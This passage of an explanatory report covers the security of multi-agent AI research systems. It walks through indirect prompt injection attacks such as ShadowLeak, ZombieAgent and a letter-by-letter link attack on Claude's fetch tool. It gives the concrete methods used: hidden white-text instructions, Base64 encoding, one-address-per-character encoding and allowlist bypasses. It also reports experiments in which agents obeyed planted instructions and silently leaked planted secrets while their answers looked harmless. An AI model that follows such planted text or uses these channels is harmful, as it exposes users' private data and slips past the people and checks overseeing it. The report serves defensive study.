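# Exfiltration, sabotage and resource exhaustion in multi-agent systems that research the web

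## The system and the three threats

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents split a task. Each agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads its instructions, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and chooses the next call. Companies now sell such agents as researchers. The deep research products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity can visit hundreds of web pages in minutes to tens of minutes and write a report with citations, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Recent products also send emails, fill in forms and write code.

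The security problem comes from combining an agent that reads pages anybody on the internet may have written with one that holds private files, passwords or the power to act, and letting the two exchange messages. Private data can leak out through the browsing agent, hostile text can reach the agent that acts, and the system can run up a large bill.

### One task, from request to email

For example, a fictional furniture maker might use a system of three agents. The orchestrator splits a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. The research agent has one tool that queries a search engine and another that fetches the page at a given web address. The operator agent can read the firm's private files, run commands in a code shell and send mail. This makes it a privileged agent, meaning one that holds private data or can run code, send messages or spend money.

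The purchasing manager asks the system to find cheaper suppliers of wood glue, check them against the current contract and mail a comparison to the finance director. The orchestrator reads this request together with the developer's standing instructions and writes a plan. It first asks the operator agent for the contract terms. The operator agent opens the file and replies in one sentence that the firm pays €4.10 a kilo for 30 tonnes a year and must give notice by 31 March.

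The orchestrator then writes a brief asking the research agent to find European suppliers that deliver 30 tonnes of wood glue a year for less than €4.10 a kilo. The research agent turns the brief into search queries, reads the titles and addresses that come back, and fetches a dozen pages, including price lists, a trade magazine and a forum thread. The full text of each page becomes part of the model's input. Some of those pages prompt new queries. The research agent then sends the orchestrator half a page of findings with links, and the orchestrator forwards them to the operator agent and tells it to work out the savings and email the result. The operator agent writes a short script, runs it and sends the email.

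By then the contract price has gone from a private file to the operator agent, the orchestrator and the research agent, and also to the search company if the research agent put it in a query. Queries and page requests are the system's egress, meaning everything it sends out to the network. In the other direction, text that a stranger posted on a forum may have reached the agent that can send mail. Free-text messages make both transfers easy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the receiving agent cannot distinguish what the sender included on purpose from what the sender should have removed.

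In security engineering, a trust boundary is a point where data passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Luo and colleagues identify five in a deep research agent, and the glue example has all of them. The first is between the user and the agent, and the second is between the agent and the web. The third is at the search results, where advertisers can buy placement and outsiders can watch the queries. The fourth is between the evidence and the plan, and the fifth is between the finished report and its readers. The fourth is specific to research, because what the agent has already read determines what it looks up next. A page can therefore influence the next search and, in a multi-agent system, what the agents delegate to one another.

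### Tokens and the bill

Language models process text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. The standing instructions, the user's request, earlier messages, tool results and the answer must all fit within it. A model retains nothing of a task between calls, so the program around it normally resends the accumulated text each time.

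Providers charge for deep research agents by calls and tokens, and a single session is already expensive, as Luo and colleagues note. Because each call includes the earlier pages again, the bill can grow faster than the number of pages read. If a research agent opens 20 pages of 5,000 tokens each, one per call, the pages total 100,000 tokens. But the model reads one page on the first call, two on the second and all 20 on the last, which makes 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1,050,000 tokens of input. Discounts for repeated text and programs that replace old pages with summaries reduce the bill. Without them, when an agent is stuck in a loop, each round costs more than the one before.

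### Instructions and data in one stream

Everything in the context window reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, whoever wrote it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs ran them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's entry, so the database engine can never execute the entry. A language model has no comparable separation, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

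Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to obey users and treat tool results as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much models rely on these tags. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on identical passages wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then tagged real user messages as tool output, the probes in four models still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, because its style outweighed its tag.

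The same team hid a command in web pages telling the agent to upload a secret file, and varied only the framing around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when its internal state least resembled its state for user text, and 70% of the time when the resemblance was greatest. The probes covered models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it remains open whether larger models separate the roles more clearly.

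Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In direct prompt injection, the user puts the overriding instruction in their own message, for example by imitating the developer. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker with no access to the system places instructions in content that an agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. David C's example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it. For the furniture maker, it would be a hidden line on a supplier's page. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into embarrassing output. He warns that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem.

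Prompt injection may involve more than instructions hidden in data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it, a claim that may be false. The researchers tested two widely used injection detectors on pairs of emails that differed in one clause, which either claimed this kind of authority or made a neutral remark. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. The researchers argue from this, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every attack without also blocking legitimate requests, because a rule that rejects unproven claims also rejects true ones. Their argument assumes that the agent cannot check the claims. A system that could look up the approval in the firm's own records would avoid the problem in that case,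 but it could hardly check every claim on the open web.

Injection success rates vary widely between tests. In a large public competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a success rate of 3.4% for each of three common strategies, one of which is impersonating an authority or the user. At that rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had made 720 attempts on Anthropic's coding agent and none had succeeded. The agent was running three recent Claude models in a mode that screens actions automatically. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that the screening could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal step of the job. Even if the attempts were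 independent and typical of what attackers will try, zero successes in 720 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. Models have become harder to fool, but designers cannot yet assume that they will resist every injection.

### Exfiltration, sabotage and resource exhaustion

Information security traditionally protects confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each of the three threats is a loss of one of these properties. Exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, is a loss of confidentiality. In the glue example, a competing supplier learns the contract price.

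Sabotage here means using the content a system reads to make it act or reach conclusions against its user's intent, which violates the system's integrity. The comparison might recommend a poor glue because somebody planted false reviews, or the operator agent might send an email that nobody at the firm wanted. The attack need not include any instruction. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues swayed product rankings by inventing a quality measure.

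Resource exhaustion means using far more tokens, calls, time or money than the task needs. The firm loses availability, because a system that has used up its budget or time cannot serve anyone. When an attacker causes it and the victim gets the bill, security researchers call it denial of wallet.

Luo and colleagues list six security goals for deep research agents, and five of them fit this scheme. Confidentiality covers the user's research intent as well as documents and session data, so merely revealing that the furniture maker is shopping for glue counts as a leak. Three goals concern integrity: that credible evidence supports the conclusions, that the owners of web content cannot rig rankings and recommendations, and that planning and tool calls follow the user's intent. One attack on the last of these is control-flow hijacking, in which content changes which agent or tool the system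 calls next. Availability and cost form a single goal, that the system should not loop endlessly or spend far more than the task needs. The sixth goal is that the agent should not turn a harmful request into a usable harmful report. It protects the public from the user, which is a different problem.

Researchers have studied some of these goals more than others. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded, 17 deal with the integrity of evidence, 12 with rankings, four with confidentiality, and one with availability and cost, with some studies counted under several goals. The evidence on leaks and excessive costs is therefore thinner than the evidence on manipulated reports.

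### Attackers, from none to the supply chain

All three harms can also occur without an attack. A research agent can put a contract price into a query unprompted, misread a page, or repeat the same searches. Luo and colleagues therefore start their scale of attackers at zero. The right-hand column applies that scale to the furniture maker.

| Level | What the attacker can do | In the glue example |
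|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing, since there is no attacker | The research agent cites a price list that does not exist |
| C1 | Publish their own pages | A supplier puts up a page written to mislead AI agents |
| C2 | Edit existing pages that others run | A supplier posts a comment on a popular woodworking forum |
| C3 | Insert entries into the search results | A supplier buys an advertising slot |
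| C4 | Submit requests to the agent | An employee misuses the system |
| C5 | Observe queries or network traffic | Someone at the search company reads the queries |
| C6 | Control the supply chain: search interfaces, page-fetching services, tool servers or sub-agents | The fetching service alters pages on their way to the research agent |

Luo and colleagues describe the order as running from weakest to strongest, but this holds only loosely. The observer at C5 only watches, yet that can be enough for exfiltration. Of the 34 studies, 23 assume an attacker at C1, and none examines C6. Realistic attackers usually do not know the user's exact queries, the model or its instructions, which makes it harder to guess what the research agent will look up.

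### The lethal trifecta

A system is exposed to exfiltration by prompt injection if it has what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. An attacker who can write the untrusted content can then try to make the system fetch the private data and send it to them. External communication includes sending mail, making any web request, loading an image, or providing a link that the user clicks.

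The furniture maker's system has all three elements, split across its agents. The research agent reads untrusted pages and sends requests to outside servers, but it cannot open the firm's files. The operator agent can open the files and send mail, but it never visits a web page. The orchestrator has no browser or file access and passes messages between the two. A hostile instruction on a supplier's page could enter the research agent's summary, pass through the orchestrator as an apparent finding, and lead the operator agent to mail out the contract. The operator agent could also return the contract's text to the orchestrator, which could then pass it to the research agent for use in its next web request. Even without an attack, the task weakens this separation, because the brief containing the €4.10 figure gives the research agent private data alongside untrusted pages and outbound requests.

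Willison describes a partly divided version of the attack, which researchers at PromptArmor demonstrated in November 2025 on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A web page posing as a software integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. Google's Gemini model read the page, collected code and access keys from the user's workspace, and had a separate browser agent open a web address containing the stolen data. Two safeguards failed. Antigravity refused direct access to the file with the keys, but the model read it through the command shell. The browser agent could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a service where anyone can record incoming requests.

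*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, makes the general point that agents that are safe alone can fail together. In one example, honest specialist agents pass an attacker's text along until it reaches a privileged tool. The review also cautions that a failure in a system of several agents does not show that the connection between them caused it. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the connection and see whether the failure persists. In the glue example, cutting the operator agent off from anything derived from the web would keep a hostile page away from the contract file and the mail tool. The page could still distort the research agent's findings, even if that agent worked alone.

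The trifecta therefore has little bearing on the other two threats. False reviews can spoil a comparison in a system that holds no private data, and a loop can use up a budget without sending anything to an attacker. To prevent exfiltration, Willison advises removing one of the three elements, usually the ability to send data out, and several designs for separating agents do this. But a research agent can't do research without sending requests, so its designers have to limit what those requests may contain or what information the agent has when it writes them.

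## Leaks through web addresses: ChatGPT deep research and Claude's fetch tool

To open a web page, a program sends a request to the server that hosts it. The domain name in the address determines which server receives the request, and the rest of the address, which can contain almost any text, tells the server what to return. If the furniture maker's research agent requests `/offers?price=4.10` from a supplier's website, the supplier receives the figure 4.10 even if no such page exists. Web servers commonly log the addresses visitors request, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), so an attacker can find the leaked data in their own server's log.

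Loading an image or previewing a link sends the same kind of request, often in the background. So even a tool that can only read pages can provide the outbound channel in the lethal trifecta.

### ShadowLeak

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT in February 2025. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services, and a single agent then both reads the mailbox and opens web pages. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, published in September 2025, describes an attack that exploited this combination. Radware, a security company that sells protection for AI agents, presented the attack as a proof of concept and reported no real victims.

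The attacker first sends the victim an ordinary-looking email about a company restructuring. The email can hide instructions in white type on a white background or in a tiny font, so that the victim overlooks them but the agent reads them. The instructions tell the agent to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the inbox, add both to the web address of the attacker's server, which is disguised as a staff directory, and open the result.

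The attack starts only when the victim gives the agent a task. In Radware's example, the victim asks deep research to go through the day's emails and check every source on a new employee process. The agent reads a genuine email from the personnel department and the attacker's email, puts the employee's details into the web address and requests it, without asking for confirmation or showing the request on the screen. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim need not click anything in the hostile email.

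Radware needed several attempts to make this work. The agent refused to send the data when the email plainly told it to, and again when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. It treated the unfamiliar address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers questioned the agent about its abilities and read the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, which showed them that it had a tool for opening pages directly. In the next version of the email, they mentioned this tool by name and told the agent to try again after errors. Some requests then got through, but not all of them included the personal data.

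The version that worked told the agent to convert the name and address to Base64 first, supposedly to protect them. Base64 is a standard way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It uses no key, so anyone can reverse it. Radware could not inspect OpenAI's software, but inferred from the agent's behaviour that the software carrying out its requests received only a harmless-looking string, whereas it might have blocked a readable name and address.

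Radware claims a success rate of 100% in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which quotes the same email, reports 50%. Neither company gives the number of runs. Radware had several versions of the email and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report, which may explain the difference. Even at 50%, an attacker could send another email if the first failed.

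The victim's firewall could not have detected ShadowLeak, because a company's firewall inspects traffic between its own computers and the internet. ShadowLeak's request went directly from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker's server, and the victim's network carried only the usual conversation with ChatGPT. In earlier attacks of this kind, the chatbot's answer included an image from the attacker's server, and the victim's browser requested the image across the company's network when it displayed the answer. A firm that ran its research agent on its own machines would at least have a record of such a request.

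OpenAI already restricted the sites from which ChatGPT could load images, but Radware observed no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. Radware also expected the attack to work through other connected services where outsiders can place text, such as shared documents and calendar invitations. It reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

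### ZombieAgent

After OpenAI's fix, ChatGPT could open web addresses only as it found them, without adding anything. This blocked ShadowLeak, because an attacker who does not yet know the employee's name cannot write an address that already contains it into the email.

On 26 September 2025, Radware reported a way around the new rule, and it later described the method in *ZombieAgent*. This time the hostile email listed 37 addresses on the attacker's server, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space. Its instructions were to find the private text, change capitals to lower case, and open the address for each character in turn. This didn't break the rule, because the agent opened each address without altering it. To leak the word "glue", for example, the agent would open the addresses ending in g, l, u and e.

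Radware also made numbered versions of each address, such as a0 for an "a" in the first position and a1 for an "a" in the second, so that the attacker can reassemble the text even if the requests arrive out of order. Covering ten positions takes 370 addresses.

Radware also found a way to make the leak continue in later conversations, using ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores notes about the user. If the user shared a hostile file with ChatGPT, instructions in the file could add a note telling it to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message. OpenAI had tried to prevent memory and connected services from being used together by blocking memory in any chat that had already used such a service. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then open the mailbox. In another variant, the attack spread to the victim's contacts.

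Radware submitted the report through Bugcrowd, which reproduced the attack on 30 September. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, and Radware published its account in January 2026.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had described the idea of leaking one character per address in 2023. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes using it when ChatGPT would open only ten addresses per prompt, which limited the leak to ten characters. OpenAI's first repair therefore blocked the attack that Radware had reported but left open an alternative that was already known.

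### How much information one request carries

In information theory, a bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent chooses among k addresses that the attacker considers equally likely, seeing which one the agent requests gives the attacker log₂(k) bits. A series of n such requests can take kⁿ different forms and carries n × log₂(k) bits.

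ZombieAgent uses 37 symbols, so each request carries log₂(37), or about 5.2 bits. A 20-character password takes 20 requests, which carry about 104 bits in total. Converting capitals to lower case would corrupt many real passwords, but an attacker could avoid this without making more requests by supplying one address for each of the 95 characters on a standard keyboard.

Adding addresses only slowly reduces the number of requests the attacker needs. With one address for every pair of the 37 symbols, the attacker needs 1,369 addresses and ten requests. With one for every group of three, the attacker needs 50,653 addresses and seven requests. Two addresses are enough if the agent makes six requests per character, since six yes-or-no choices can distinguish 64 symbols. The amount of data leaked grows in proportion to the number of requests but only logarithmically with the number of addresses,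 so halving the permitted requests reduces the leak more than halving the list of addresses.

Many business secrets are also much shorter than a password. A price between €0.00 and €9.99 has 1,000 possible values, so three requests are enough to leak it if there is one address for each digit from 0 to 9. A competing supplier needs only one request, to one of two pages, to learn whether the furniture maker pays more than €4 a kilo. A cap of ten requests would stop someone from stealing the whole contract this way, but would not protect the price.

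### OpenAI's public index

After ZombieAgent, OpenAI barred ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless the address appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat, according to the Ars Technica article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*. In its January 2026 post, OpenAI described a more general version of the rule. The company runs a crawler, a program that collects public web addresses as a search engine does. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens an address automatically, OpenAI's software checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact address. If not, the software instructs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

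The reasoning is that an address already public on the web, independently of any conversation, is much less likely to contain a user's private data. An address with an employee's name attached, as in ShadowLeak, would normally fail the check. ZombieAgent's 37 addresses would fail too, unless the attacker had first got the crawler to record them.

OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites but found that this was not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can begin at a trusted domain and end at the attacker's server. A strict list would also trigger frequent warnings, and users who see too many warnings learn to click through them. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying its Safe Url mechanism to both searches and page visits in deep research. When the mechanism detects that information from the conversation would go to a third party, it either blocks the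 request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

Rehberger reviews the rule in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He considers it a significant improvement but points out that an attacker can still leak data through addresses that the crawler has already indexed. A blog with 36 indexed articles can serve as an alphabet if the hostile text assigns a letter or digit to each article. A large site could supply a vocabulary of thousands of entries. Rehberger notes that OpenAI acknowledges this gap in its technical paper.

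He suggests storing each page for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session. Either measure would interfere with an alphabet that has one page per character, because the agent has to open the page for "a" three times to spell "banana". But ZombieAgent's numbered addresses already avoid repeats. To leak 20 characters this way, an attacker would need 740 indexed pages instead of 37, which takes more preparation but is feasible on a large site.

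Rehberger also doubts that every team at OpenAI will apply the rule. An earlier address check, introduced in December 2023, was missing from the company's macOS and iOS apps.

### Claude's fetch tool

Anthropic took a different approach with web_fetch, a tool that lets its Claude models open web pages and PDF files. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, whether from the user, the results of tools that the developer runs, or earlier searches and fetched pages. It cannot open an address it has composed itself. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so an attacker cannot get around it by persuading the model.

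The documentation warned that some risk of exfiltration remained. It advised concerned developers to consider disabling the tool, limiting the number of fetches or restricting the tool to domains known to be safe. The number of fetches was unlimited by default.

When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison thought the ban on composed addresses was its most useful protection. He also saw a weakness in how many applications paste outside content into what the software treats as the user's message, because a hostile address in that content would count as the user's own. Results from the developer's tools pose the same problem. In a multi-agent system, one agent's reply often reaches another as a tool result, so the second agent could be allowed to fetch a link that came from a hostile page. A later version of Anthropic's documentation includes a setting that excludes addresses seen only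 in tool results.

In July 2026, Ayush Paul published a successful attack on Claude's memory of the user's past conversations. It used a different part of the rule, the permission to follow links in fetched pages. Paul built a website for a fictional coffee shop that showed hostile text only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude, so a person checking the site in a normal browser would not have seen it. The text claimed that AI assistants had to authenticate themselves by navigating to their user's profile letter by letter.

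Each page had a link for every letter and one for a hyphen. Each link opened a page with the same choices and an address one character longer. Claude followed these links to spell out Paul's name, employer and home town. According to *The Read-Only Lie*, a post by dyb on a personal blog, Paul had never told Claude the town. Claude had inferred it from the name of a high school hackathon. A user who checked the stored notes for sensitive facts could therefore miss one that the agent could infer.

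Every address came from a page that Claude had fetched, so the rule permitted each request. Each page had 27 links, so each choice of link leaked 4.75 bits. dyb estimates that the attack took about 30 requests and leaked about 143 bits.

Paul's server could generate each page on request, so the site did not need a list of addresses in advance. After ten choices, there are 27¹⁰ possible addresses, or about 206 trillion, and the last address requested contains the entire word. A crawler could have recorded at most a tiny fraction of these addresses beforehand, so OpenAI's rule would probably have stopped this version of the attack.

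Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic paid Paul no reward because, it said, it had already found the problem internally. Anthropic then removed the tool's ability to follow links in pages it had fetched, which makes the tool less useful for research. If the furniture maker's research agent finds a trade magazine article that links to a manufacturer's price list, it can no longer follow the link. It has to find the price list through a search or get the address from the user. As a compromise, dyb suggests letting the agent follow links only on domains that the user has named in the conversation.

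### What a rule about addresses can guarantee

The table summarises the rules and the ways around them. The last column includes both attacks that researchers demonstrated and routes that remain possible in principle.

| Product and period | Addresses the agent may open without confirmation | How private data can leave |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research, until August 2025 | No general restriction that Radware could observe | In the address itself (ShadowLeak) |
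| ChatGPT, until December 2025 | Any address, exactly as provided | Through a choice among fixed addresses (ZombieAgent) |
| ChatGPT, since then | Addresses from the user or a public index | Through a choice among indexed pages |
| Claude's fetch tool, until July 2026 | Addresses from the user, the developer's tools, search results or fetched pages | Through a choice among links on a hostile page (Paul) |
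| Claude's fetch tool, since then | The same, without links from fetched pages | Through a choice among search results |

OpenAI's current rule depends on whether an address was public before the agent requested it, while Anthropic's depends on how the address entered the conversation. Unless the user supplies the address, both now usually require a crawler or search engine to have found the page first. This makes it harder for an attacker to create addresses to suit a particular secret. But anyone can publish pages and wait for them to be indexed, so an attacker can still obtain some addresses that the rules allow.

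Such a rule can guarantee, at most, that the agent does not write private data into an address. OpenAI similarly aims to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself, but does not promise that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. Under either company's rule, what the agent knows can still influence which page it chooses.

This kind of leak does not require a prompt injection. Suppose a glue supplier has two public pages, one for buyers who currently pay less than €4 a kilo and one for buyers who pay more. A research agent whose brief includes its company's current price of €4.10 a kilo would sensibly open the second page. The supplier then learns one bit about the contract, that the price is above €4, although the agent has followed its instructions and the address rule. A human buyer might well do the same, but an agent can make many such choices in a few minutes. To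 prevent the leak, the designer would have to keep the price out of the brief.

If the agent does need private data, capping the number of requests at least limits how much can leak. Monitoring can catch the cruder methods. dyb proposes looking for rapid requests to one site in which each address is one character longer than the last. This would have caught Paul's attack, but an attacker who uses existing articles to stand for letters would produce no such pattern.

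A list of approved domains can offer stronger protection, because an agent's choice reveals nothing to an attacker who cannot observe any of the sites on the list. The difficulty is finding sites for which this is true. Willison has collected several cases in which an approved domain itself carried the data out:

- The email program Superhuman allowed images from Google's document domain, which also hosts Google Forms. An attacker's form could record data from the victim's emails.
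- Anthropic's Cowork, a version of Claude that works with a user's files, could contact Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor made it upload files there using an access key that belonged to the attacker.
- Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

Mistakes in checking addresses against the list can also let outsiders get around it. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6486* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which tested only whether a domain name began with a trusted name. The end of a domain name determines who owns it, so an attacker could have passed the test by putting the trusted name in front of their own. Tenable's *TRA-2025-06* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's earlier address check could be bypassed through its automatic approval of addresses at bing.com.

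Some requests bypass the agent's page-opening tool. PromptArmor found that if an agent writes a link in Slack or Telegram, the messaging app may request the page to show a preview. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval, and images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the emails. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT data leakage via a hidden outbound channel* reports a leak from the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code. A rule for the page-opening tool alone covers none of these routes, so designers have to restrict network access for the whole system.

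All of these routes require the attacker to get the model to cooperate. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is meant to stop the rest. *The Framing Gap* (August 2026) tested whether hostile content can make agents disclose secrets. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while the model accessed directly through OpenAI's programming interface leaked in up to 100% of trials. Zero leaks in 48 trials is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The researchers could not see inside the product, so they could not tell which of its protections made the difference.

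## Web pages that ask agents for private data: two experiments and Alibaba Cloud

Two research groups have measured how often models send out private data when a web page contains a request for it. One group works at eBay, the other at the German company Smart Labs AI and the University of Augsburg. Both built their own agents and planted fake secrets, so that they could check a server log to see whether a secret had arrived. The leak rate ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model.

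### A hostile link preview

Many assistants fetch a link as soon as it appears in a conversation and add the page's title, description and text to the model's context window. The description often comes from the page's metadata, which search engines and messaging apps use but browsers do not display, so a user could read the whole page without seeing it. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack through these automatic previews implicit prompt injection, because the user never asked for the text that contains the attack.

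Their agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2024, running on local hardware. Its context window contained an invented secret, and its standing instructions explained only how to call the tools. The user always asked the agent to summarise a page. The page contained an instruction, presented as a routine technical requirement, to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

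The researchers placed this instruction in the page's body, title, metadata or link text. The agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret whole or in pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. When the instruction asked for the whole secret at once, the agent did so in 238 of 240 runs, and an instruction in the title alone worked every time. Splitting the secret across several requests made each request less conspicuous, but the attack failed more often. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a safety check of the answers alone would have missed them.

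In 120 further runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that network traffic is a reliable sign of an attack. But the agent could hardly have contacted an address it had never seen, and a company watching its own research agent does not know in advance which address belongs to an attacker. The test also could not detect private data leaking through ordinary search queries, which can happen without any hostile instruction.

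Instructions of this kind already exist on public websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 221 prompt injections in metadata tags and eight in page titles. The metadata injections came from 61 hosts, and many were in the fields that messaging apps use for previews. These counts include all prompt injections, not only those that ask for private data.

Previews in messaging apps can also leak data. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw AI Agent Flaws Could Enable Prompt Injection and Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that PromptArmor demonstrated this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines.

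### Warnings in the prompt and blocks on the network

Lan and colleagues also compared defences, again with 30 runs for each. The hostile instruction was in the page's body and asked for the whole secret at once.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which a request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 67% | 67% |
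| Tags marking page content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 57% | 57% |
| List of approved domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Block on words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Block on random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The warning to obey only the user and treat web content as data stopped a third of the attacks. The tags alone stopped none, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify who wrote a text more by its style than by its tag. Adding tags to the warning reduced successful attacks from 20 to 17 out of 30, a difference that could easily be chance.

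The list of approved domains worked even though the model tried to send the data every time, but this result was guaranteed because the researchers deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was not on the list. They acknowledge that data can also leave through approved sites, as in the cases Willison collected. The block on suspicious addresses relied on signs such as the word "collect" in the path. The attacker's address in the paper's examples contains that word, so an attacker could get past this part of the rule by renaming the page.

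The last two rows are hard to interpret. These filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when something monitors them, but they describe no way the model could have known about the filter. Some other difference between the runs may explain the drop.

The block on random-looking values also can't catch short secrets. It uses Shannon entropy, which is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each character's share of the text. For a text of n characters, entropy is at most log₂ n, which it reaches when every character is different. The filter blocked values above 4 bits, and log₂ 16 is 4, so no secret of 16 characters or fewer can trigger it. The furniture maker's €4.10 would pass, and so would a 20-character sample key in the paper, which scores about 3.85 bits.

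As a longer-term solution, Lan and colleagues propose labelling all web content and any tool call it influences. The software could then block a labelled call or ask the user. This would be difficult to apply strictly to a research agent, because almost every request after the first page depends on something the agent has read and would carry the label.

### Company files and a web search tool

In the eBay experiment, the secret was already in the model's context. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that had to fetch the secret first. The agent could search a store of company files and open web pages. In their scenario, which resembles the glue example, an engineering firm's agent looks for gear suppliers and comes across a fake supplier directory or industry blog.

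To simplify the test, the researchers skipped the search and sent the agent straight to a hostile blog post, which the user asked it to summarize. The post contained part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence. It also contained instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up a secret about a fictional Project Alpha, insert it into a web address and open that address.

The researchers started from 89 attack templates and used each in its original form and in 11 altered versions. Some alterations made the text longer or shorter, reworded it or translated it into Hindi. Others disguised it with Base64, binary code, emoji, invisible characters, random capitals or the control codes that format text in a terminal. The researchers tried each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once on 28 models.

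xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of the attacks. Next came Inception's Mercury at 29.1% and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B at 28.3%. Half of the models leaked in 1.4% of attacks or fewer, and six never leaked, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Grok 4 alone accounts for about a third of all the successful attacks, so averages across the 28 models depend heavily on it.

Rall and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its leak rate. Four model families in the test included a smaller and a larger version of the same generation:

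| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8.2% (32 billion parameters) | 28.3% (235 billion) |
| Llama 4 | 14.8% (109 billion) | 10.1% (402 billion) |
| Hermes 4 | 6.0% (70 billion) | 0.1% (406 billion) |
| gpt-oss | 1.0% (21 billion) | 0.0% (117 billion) |

The researchers think a model's training matters more than its size. They attribute the strong results of OpenAI's models to training that teaches a model to rank instructions by their source. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and several models from Google and Amazon did about as well. Results also varied within one company, xAI, whose Grok 3 mini leaked data in only 4.5% of attacks. Help Net Security's *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches* notes that the researchers do not claim to rank vendors by security.

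Most alterations made the attacks less effective. The original texts and those with added terminal codes each succeeded in just over 12% of attempts, while the binary versions never succeeded. Rall and colleagues explain that no model could decode the binary text. They interpret the poor results for Base64 as a sign that models now detect it, but a failure to decode it would produce the same results. ShadowLeak used Base64 to disguise the outgoing data, so we can't tell from this result whether that trick still works.

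Several of the most effective templates had been public since at least 2023, some of them in the dataset of a hacking competition. The best template worked unaltered on about 30% of the models. Rall and colleagues conclude that developers do not systematically train their models on known attacks, and they call for a public attack catalogue modelled on CVE, the standard list of known software flaws. Six models resisted every old template, which suggests that a catalogue would mainly help the developers of the other models.

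### What the experiments can tell us about deployed agents

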